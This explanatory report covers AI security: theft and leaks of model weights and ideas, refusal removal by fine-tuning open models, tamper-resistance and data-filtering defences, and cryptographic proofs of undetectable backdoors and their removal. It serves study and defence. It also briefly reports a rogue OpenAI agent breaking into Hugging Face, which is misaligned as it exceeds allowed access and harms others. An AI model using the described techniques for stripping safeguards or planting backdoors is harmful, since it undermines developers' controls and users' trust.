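A competitor can also gain a great deal without stealing any weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, someone who steals two years of a rival's ideas might need only about an eighth of the computing.

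The report lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. A company can choose different levels for its ideas and its weights, but protecting its ideas also requires protecting its models suitably, because the weights reveal some of the methods used to make the models.

A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and log every access, but an idea is spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. An idea may also be short enough to explain in one conversation. Limits on outgoing traffic don't prevent its theft, since a page of notes passes through a one-megabit connection in less than a second. A company also can't take back what an employee has learned when that employee leaves for a competitor.

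The people consulted for the study rated human intelligence gathering and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Some leaks happen without an attacker, such as when an employee says too much at a conference.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know all of it. This slows work, because researchers learn from one another's projects. At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list shielded facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect protecting this knowledge to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does. If a company's best researchers left over such rules, it would lose some of the knowledge it was trying to keep.

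### The record of leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and offered its weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them on the public forum 4chan. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. RAND refers to these two cases when it counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two". Neither leak required a break-in, because people outside the companies already had the files.

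In the best-documented theft from a large AI developer, an employee took technical documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The documents described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

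A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. On August 20 a federal judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft and did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. In October the United States imposed sanctions on his company and four entities connected with a Chinese investment firm. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

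Although the theft was unsophisticated, it went on for 11 months inside one of the world's most experienced technology companies. A bandwidth cap meant to protect weights would not have slowed the thief, because 2,000 pages, even at a generous 100 kilobytes each, would pass through a one-megabit-per-second connection in under half an hour.

Ideas may also have been the target at OpenAI. On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested an engineer who had worked there since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the complaint. OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference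 room about two days after it was installed. Its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorised to enter. Staff later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

In the following weeks, prosecutors also alleged that he had ties to the Saudi government, uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports further allegations that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son. None of this has been tested at trial, and he is presumed innocent. Bhutia's *Espionage Comes For AI* suggests that this may be the first confirmed case of spying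 inside an AI company, but "confirmed" is premature while the charge is unproven.

As of December 2026, no company or government is known to have confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a closed frontier model. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and one that does may prefer to keep quiet.

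The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that the weights have not been stolen. A company that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported such campaigns as recently as July 2026. But an intelligence agency might steal weights and not share them with its country's companies. It could also use the model privately, so the developer would have no chance to recognise the model's answers.

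### Spies, job applicants and office security

Congress held at least two hearings on the subject in the summer of 2026. In June, witnesses told the House Select Committee on China that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). Others at the hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Developers also have a practical reason for caution, since treating employees as suspects because of their nationality would drive away honest researchers and miss spies of other nationalities. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

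Developers have responded with security measures like those of defence contractors. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation published on November 24, which relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

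Planted job candidates are one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, and at least one developer says it has seen something similar. In a filing before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states or competitors might pressure employees after they join. Many of the risks companies list in such filings are hypothetical, but Anthropic reported the false applications as something that had already happened. It didn't attribute all of them to governments, and some of the applicants may have wanted only a salary.

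### What developers and outsiders say about current security

Anthropic gave one of the more specific public accounts of its own security level in May 2025, when it applied a stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It did not aim to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or sophisticated insiders. On RAND's scale, this is close to SL3, minus protection against the most difficult insider threats, and well short of SL4. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained this standard.

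Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Its safety framework of February 2025 recommended security roughly equivalent to SL2 for models that could give significant help with some kinds of weapons or cyberattack, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The company presented the SL4 recommendation as something for the whole field to adopt. These recommendations don't reveal what level Google has reached. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously, but didn't name a class of attacker that its defences should stop.

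Outside assessments are also cautious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels for protecting ideas, and could probably begin on the third level now. The top two levels might need government help, which may be slow to arrive, judging by the former officials' testimony in July.

None of this is an inspection of any company's defences. Developers have good reason to keep the details private, because a full description would help a thief. But RAND's benchmarks require reviews by outsiders from SL2 upward, and SL3 adds tests by an elite external team with access to the system's design and code. A developer could publish the conclusion of such a test, including which attackers the team thinks the developer could stop, without revealing how the defences work.

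## Altering a model whose weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer needs to protect them from theft, but it also gives up most of its other controls. Before release, it can still decide what the weights contain. Several research groups have tried to build in safeguards that survive tampering.

### How refusals come off

Most chat models learn to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, and studies from 2023 found that a little more training undoes this. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service and without access to the weights. Lermen and colleagues did the same to Meta's open Llama 2 models, which have up to 70 billion weights, for under $200. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in each of 13 open chat models depended largely on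 a single direction in the model's internal vectors, so a small edit to the weights removed most refusals without further training.

Pretraining gives a model its knowledge and skills. Refusal training is brief by comparison, and mostly changes whether the model uses those skills for certain kinds of request. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues that calls this kind of change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Removing the wrapper takes very little training because the model doesn't have to learn anything new.

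The same is true of much larger models. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic published its own tests of the model a month after the weights came out, and Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) summarises the figures. Anthropic's researchers altered the weights with about 2,200 hours of GPU time, worth roughly $4,400. The share of clearly harmful requests the model refused fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no drop in its score on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Other people had put modified copies online within days of the release.

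*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes several simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Some require access that Claude's customers don't have, so the comparison reflects the difference between open and closed release as well as the quality of each company's training. Vonk also points out that Anthropic profits from keeping its weights private and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Fasano and colleagues complain that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". This is harsh, since the model refused nine in ten harmful requests, but those refusals don't offer much protection because someone can remove them for $1,200.

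Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests, so an attacker has little refusal behavior to remove. GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

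### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

One response is to rehearse the attack during training. Tamirisa and colleagues described a well-known version, called TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). In simplified form, training searches for weights *w* that make this sum as small as possible:

*H(A(w)) + λE(w)*

Here *A(w)* stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, *H* measures how harmful a model is, *E* measures the model's errors on ordinary tasks, and *λ* sets how much those errors count. Ordinary safety training reduces *H(w)*, the harm before any attack. TAR instead searches for weights that an attacker can't quickly fine-tune into a harmful model.

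Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method on restricting knowledge about weapons and on refusals. They concluded that it was the first to hold up under the demanding set of attacks they used, and that resistance to tampering was achievable for open models.

Independent tests were much less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly. TAR also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Across the methods researchers have tried, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have consistently been enough to undo the protection. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

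One reason may be that the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate in the formula's *A*, and an attacker can then try a different one. KataGo's defenders had the same problem with newly trained attackers.

Che and colleagues got their best results from a different method, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that text on a forbidden subject scrambles its internal vectors while other text leaves them unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning a protected model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the protection quickly disappeared. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without knowing it.

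People want open models partly because they can fine-tune them, so any defence of this type has to block harmful fine-tuning while allowing useful fine-tuning. This is difficult because both are the same operation on different text, and the developer can't control who does it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models instead of training the models not to share it. They filtered out text related to these threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

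The filter had two stages. The team first used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, they ran the flagged documents from the last stage of training through a small classifier trained to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology. This cut the share discarded at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

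The team measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading didn't noticeably fall.

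The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the sensitive documents. The models substantially resisted this training for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with only post-training safeguards could withstand. The attack was also longer than any in the earlier studies the researchers compared. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' scores.

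O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost around $70 at the rate of $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. A frontier model would take far more computing. The researchers expect the shortage of good training text to be a bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. Their expectation is plausible, but nobody has established how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

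### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when it is in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the text even when it contained the answer, so each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses.

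| Safeguard | Long fine-tuning on the removed subject | Answer supplied in the prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Mostly held | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed early | Held | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Mostly held | Held | Failed |

How much the weakness matters depends on where the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find dangerous material with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little. This seems right for simple facts, but it's less reassuring for a capable model that can combine many papers or explain them to a beginner. Multiple-choice tests don't measure those abilities. The weakness also helps legitimate biologists, who can give a filtered model the papers it needs.

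The team also tried adding false information about the sensitive subjects, hoping to make the truth harder to relearn. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing.

Filtering training data seems to work for some kinds of harm and not for others. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text weren't consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text, because neither requires particular facts.

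All these results come from small models that were not trained to follow instructions and were weaker than other open models of their size. The study is good evidence that filtering works better than the alternatives, but no comparable test on a frontier model is public.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied a similar idea to a model near the frontier, removing cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it didn't want the release to push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

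| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since a developer that reported only the final score would have appeared to have achieved almost nothing.

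Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biological threats. Writing an exploit draws on the same understanding of code as finding and fixing bugs, and Moonshot was selling K3.1 Pro as a programming model. That understanding isn't confined to a small set of documents, so by the reasoning of O'Brien and colleagues, removing documents should have only a limited effect.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model shares K3's base and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot made its cuts after the model had learned from whatever was in K3's pretraining data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. K3.1 Pro would then be closer to the older methods, which fine-tuning easily undoes. Moonshot has not published a test of how much fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points.

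Even a perfect filter would cover only one company's model. An attacker deterred by K3.1 Pro's cuts could download a rival model that scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Still, a developer does no extra harm if its model is no better at hacking than the best one already freely available.

### What openness gives attackers and defenders

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what a developer loses by publishing weights. The developer can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, or withdraw the model. These losses are permanent, because a later and safer version doesn't replace the copies already on people's machines. GLM-5.2 did relatively well against attempts to trick it with prompts, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also points out that someone running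 the model on their own hardware can get around such safeguards, however robust they are.

Hardware still excludes some people, because GLM-5.3 comes in 141 files and needs data-centre machines. But anyone can rent those machines, and Vonk says the barrier has fallen from an access programme for vetted defenders to "a rental bill".

Defenders get the same freedom. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to analyse data from the attack, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). The story fed fears that restrictions on American models would drive security work to Chinese ones. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged another company's request for a security scan. A filter that can't distinguish defenders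 from attackers will block some of both, and a defender in the middle of an incident may not have time to apply for special access.

Researchers also need weights to study how models fail. Souly and colleagues could test how long a backdoor lasts in Pythia because its developers had published it, and O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models so that others can look for the missing knowledge. AISI says that some of its safety research depends on open weights. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. Users also get a model that no provider can withdraw, reprice or quietly change.

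Much of the disagreement is about timing. AISI found that the best open models of mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. During this gap, defenders with access to the closed models can find and fix flaws before everyone else gets similar tools. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to a group of trusted users, who Fasano and colleagues say found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 was released.

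That is a good argument for giving defenders a head start with the most capable hacking models, but a weaker one against ever publishing them, since they remain useful for defence after the head start ends. The current delay exists because the leading developers happen to keep their weights private, not because of a policy, and it would vanish if an open developer took the lead.

### What people do with altered models

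Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered models advertised as having had their safeguards removed, but it is much less clear what people use them for. Some of the demand presumably comes from novelists, security staff and people who are tired of needless refusals.

By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted this and thought it weakened the case for banning open models. By the end of the month he was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. But Lambert also thought the strain on security teams looked like a sign that the system was working, because more people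 were patching software. A rise in disclosed flaws doesn't show whether attackers or defenders found them, or whether the model involved was open, closed or altered.

The lack of attributed attacks may also reflect how hard they are to trace. Anthropic could count Moonshot's and DeepSeek's requests to Claude because they all passed through its servers. An altered model on a rented or private machine sends nothing back to its developer, so investigators would probably have to find the machine, or find the model's name left in the attacker's code.

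## A proof that some planted backdoors cannot be found

A company that downloads an open model, or pays a supplier to train one and hand over the files, can inspect every weight and still miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no practical inspection can reveal the tampering, as long as certain problems used in cryptography are as hard as they seem.

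### The bank and its supplier

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier approves or rejects loans based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank keeps back some past applications and checks that the model handles them correctly.

A dishonest supplier can easily pass this test because its model is accurate on ordinary applications. But the supplier has kept a secret key that lets it change a few small details in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The supplier could then sell this service to people the bank would have turned down.

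Spot checks are very unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the altered applications are so rare. If one application in a billion set off the hidden behaviour, a bank that tested 10,000 random applications would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one that did.

This supplier has much more control than someone who plants documents on the web for a developer to collect. It chooses the training code and the random numbers that training starts from, and it can edit the finished weights.

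### What "undetectable" means

The bank could try something cleverer than measuring accuracy, such as looking for odd statistics in the weights. The definition of undetectability therefore covers every test that a computer could run in a reasonable time. Suppose a test *D* outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if this difference is negligible for every efficient *D*:

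*|Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(honest model) = 1]|*

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If an efficient test raises an alarm for 3% of honest models, it also raises one for almost exactly 3% of backdoored models, so an alarm doesn't help the bank tell whether its model has a backdoor.

The definition compares the supplier's model with what honest training would have produced, so it requires a precise account of honest training. This requirement has made the proof hard to extend to ordinary models.

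In this research, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the client's access, since the supplier built the model and can see all of it.

### A client who can only send queries

The first theorem uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. An inspector could test thousands of inputs without triggering the backdoor, because the inspector can't forge a signature.

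The backdoored model gives the honest model's answer unless the input carries a valid signature, which only someone with the supplier's key can make. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can do this with any method of training a classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

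Without the key, the bank can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. If it caught one fraudulent application, it would know that something was wrong, but it couldn't use that example to work out another.

The bank would have a much better chance of finding the backdoor if it had the model's files. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the signature check is explicit in the weights, where an inspector could easily find it. So this theorem mainly limits auditors who have only query access. A company that sells answers through an API could also cheat these auditors more simply, by using ordinary software on its servers to give chosen users different answers or to switch to another model after the audit.

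### A client who sees the weights and the training data

The paper's other main theorem gives the client the architecture, all the weights and the training data. In return, it covers a much narrower class of model. The method is called random Fourier features, and Rahimi and Recht introduced it in 2007. The classifier has a single hidden layer:

*h(x) = sign[w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))]*

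The training program draws the numbers *g* and *b* at random and never changes them. It learns only the weights *w*, which set how much each random feature counts towards a yes or a no.

A dishonest supplier can run this program faithfully on the client's own data and tamper only with the supposedly random numbers, hiding a pattern in them that the supplier can use later. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient test for the pattern would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical problem is to find a very short step from one grid point to another. This is easy in two dimensions, but no efficient method is publicly known for hundreds of dimensions, even for a quantum computer. Newer forms of encryption rely on the same difficulty. If someone found an efficient method, the proof would no longer guarantee that the pattern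 is undetectable.

The paper also has a version of the proof for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. This version assumes instead that nobody can efficiently find a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random graph. Eggen and colleagues note that its guarantee is slightly weaker. A test's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the neural network grows, but too slowly to count as negligible by cryptographers' standards.

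The lattice-based backdoor is easy to copy. An outsider who has seen a single altered input can alter any other, so a supplier that sold the service to one applicant would risk letting everyone else use it for free.

### Certifying that a model is robust

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model give the wrong answer, and a robust classifier has none. Suppose a training method always produced robust classifiers. A supplier that could plant an undetectable backdoor in these models could produce versions in which every input has an adversarial example. An efficient certifier that approved 99% of the honest models and rejected 99% of the backdoored ones would be a test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. Any efficient certifier must therefore approve both kinds at almost the same rate, however good the training method is.

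Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certification and conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That conclusion is fair for a client who can only send queries, but too strong for one who has the weights, because they proved that case only for networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the lattice-based backdoor provides. The same attack must work on networks without the backdoor, because otherwise it would reveal which networks have one. Those networks therefore weren't robust in the first place. This leaves a gap in Goldwasser and colleagues' argument that the key was valuable because it needed far smaller changes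 than natural adversarial examples do.

### Large language models and later extensions

The theorem for clients who see the weights does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. These models also start from random weights, but training changes all of them across many layers. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), this matters because the proof compares tampered weights with a known random distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of a trained model's weights. The proof also uses a single-layer network, which avoids the problem of working out how a change in one layer affects the others.

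The query-only theorem is closer to covering language models, but it concerns classifiers that take numbers and return yes or no. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to language models and to clients who see the weights. But the paper assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can understand how they work. The obfuscation this requires exists in theory but is far too slow to use. For language models, the paper also assumes a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and it describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

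*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* instead adds random noise to the weights of an already trained image classifier, which gives the proof the known distribution it would otherwise lack. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof then compares the backdoored model with a noised copy rather than with the original. An honest supplier would have no obvious reason to deliver the noised version, so a client might find the noise itself suspicious.

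Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two modern types of image classifier, ResNet18 and a vision transformer. In experiments, five standard defences failed to remove the backdoors without ruining the model. But the claim that nobody can detect the backdoors is a conjecture, and it applies only when the client has no clean copy for comparison.

The strongest of the new proofs is by Bogdanov and colleagues. It covers deep networks, and detection fails even with unlimited computing power. In these models the supplier can turn any input into a quite different one that the model treats as almost the same, which could let a forbidden item pass for a permitted one. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, any test's advantage is at most roughly:

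*√(m/n)*

If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, compressing a million numbers into 100 would limit the advantage to about one percentage point. Honest models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, though nobody can find them efficiently. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find a pair but still couldn't show that the supplier had planted it.

The proof requires the first layer's weights to be random and stay fixed during training, the inputs to be whole numbers within a fixed range, and the later layers not to stretch or shrink distances too much. Large language models don't meet these conditions, since developers normally train the first layer along with the others.

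| Work | What the client sees | Models covered | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Answers only | Any classifier | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random features | Proof, if lattice problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Networks that the developer has obfuscated | Proof, if strong obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
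| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Weights | Trained image classifiers with added noise | Proof, under a hardness assumption |
| Eggen and colleagues | Weights, but no clean copy | Two types of trained image classifier | Conjecture and experiments |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Proof, whatever the client's computing power |

One result does concern transformer language models. Eggen and colleagues describe 2024 work by Draguns and others on backdoors that nobody can efficiently trigger without the key, even with access to the weights. The method doesn't guarantee that the backdoor's presence stays hidden, so an inspector might notice something strange in the weights but be unable to find out what it does.

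No proof yet covers undetectable backdoors in ordinary language models, so it remains possible that such a model contains one or that someone could plant one. Practical methods may find backdoors whose makers did not use cryptography.

### Checking the training or retraining the model

A client could ask the supplier to prove that it trained the model correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their full-access backdoor changes only those numbers and otherwise follows the training program exactly. The client could supply the numbers itself, or several independent parties could generate them together. This approach works if the supplier only rents out computing power. It is harder if the client is also paying for the supplier's expertise and doesn't know what the right program is.

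*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which an untrusted trainer produces a record of the training that others can check with little computation. The verifier has the model's complete starting state. By the logic of the 2022 theorem, the check protects the client only if the trainer didn't choose that state, because tampered starting numbers look random too.

A client could also try to destroy the backdoor by training the delivered model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that the usual training method no longer changes it. A client who tried to fine-tune such a model would presumably notice that it had not changed. They left open whether a backdoor hidden in the weights could survive training that does change the model.

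### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a client may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there weren't any. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper.

Their method adapts an older way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and it is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find *x + y*, choose a random number *u*, ask the program for *x + u* and *y − u*, then ask it to add the two results. The *u* cancels out:

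*(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y*

All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with a new *u* each time and takes the most common result, the correct answer fails to win a majority only about 1% of the time. The user never asks the program to add *x* and *y* directly, so an error planted on that sum has little effect.

The 2024 paper extends this to machine learning, using only queries to the suspect model. The answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. But the method works only for tasks with a known structure, where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has identified a comparable structure in tasks such as writing an email or a computer program, and the researchers describe their evidence as preliminary.

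The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defence, which averages the model's answers over many slightly altered versions of each input. This works if the random changes are larger than the change the supplier needs to make to the input. But a supplier that knows how large the random changes will be can design its backdoor around them, for example by corrupting the answers for every nearby input. The newer method avoids this problem by querying the model at random points far from the suspicious input.

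### When a defender can catch a trigger in use

A client might not be able to tell whether a model has a backdoor but could still recognise an attempt to use it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* and the kind of inputs it will receive.
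2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with *f* on all but a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

The trigger has to be random. If attackers could choose it, they could make the honest and altered functions look alike, and no defence would work.

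With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by retraining. The defender uses the suspect model to label many small sets of random inputs, trains a new model on each set and combines their answers on the current input by vote. If *ε* is small enough, most sets contain no altered answers, so the vote usually matches the honest function. If the suspect model disagrees with the vote, that suggests the trigger is present.

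How well this works depends on the VC dimension, *d*, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. The defender's lowest possible chance of failure is roughly proportional to *dε*, so backdoors are harder to detect in more flexible types of function, which have a larger *d*. With a *d* of one million, the defender would do well against a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, but perhaps no better than guessing against one that affects one in a million.

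The defender can do this efficiently for any type of function that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. For small decision trees, a faster defence works if all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the checks the tree makes on each input and rejects the input if the count is unusually high. But if strong obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against general programs of moderate size.

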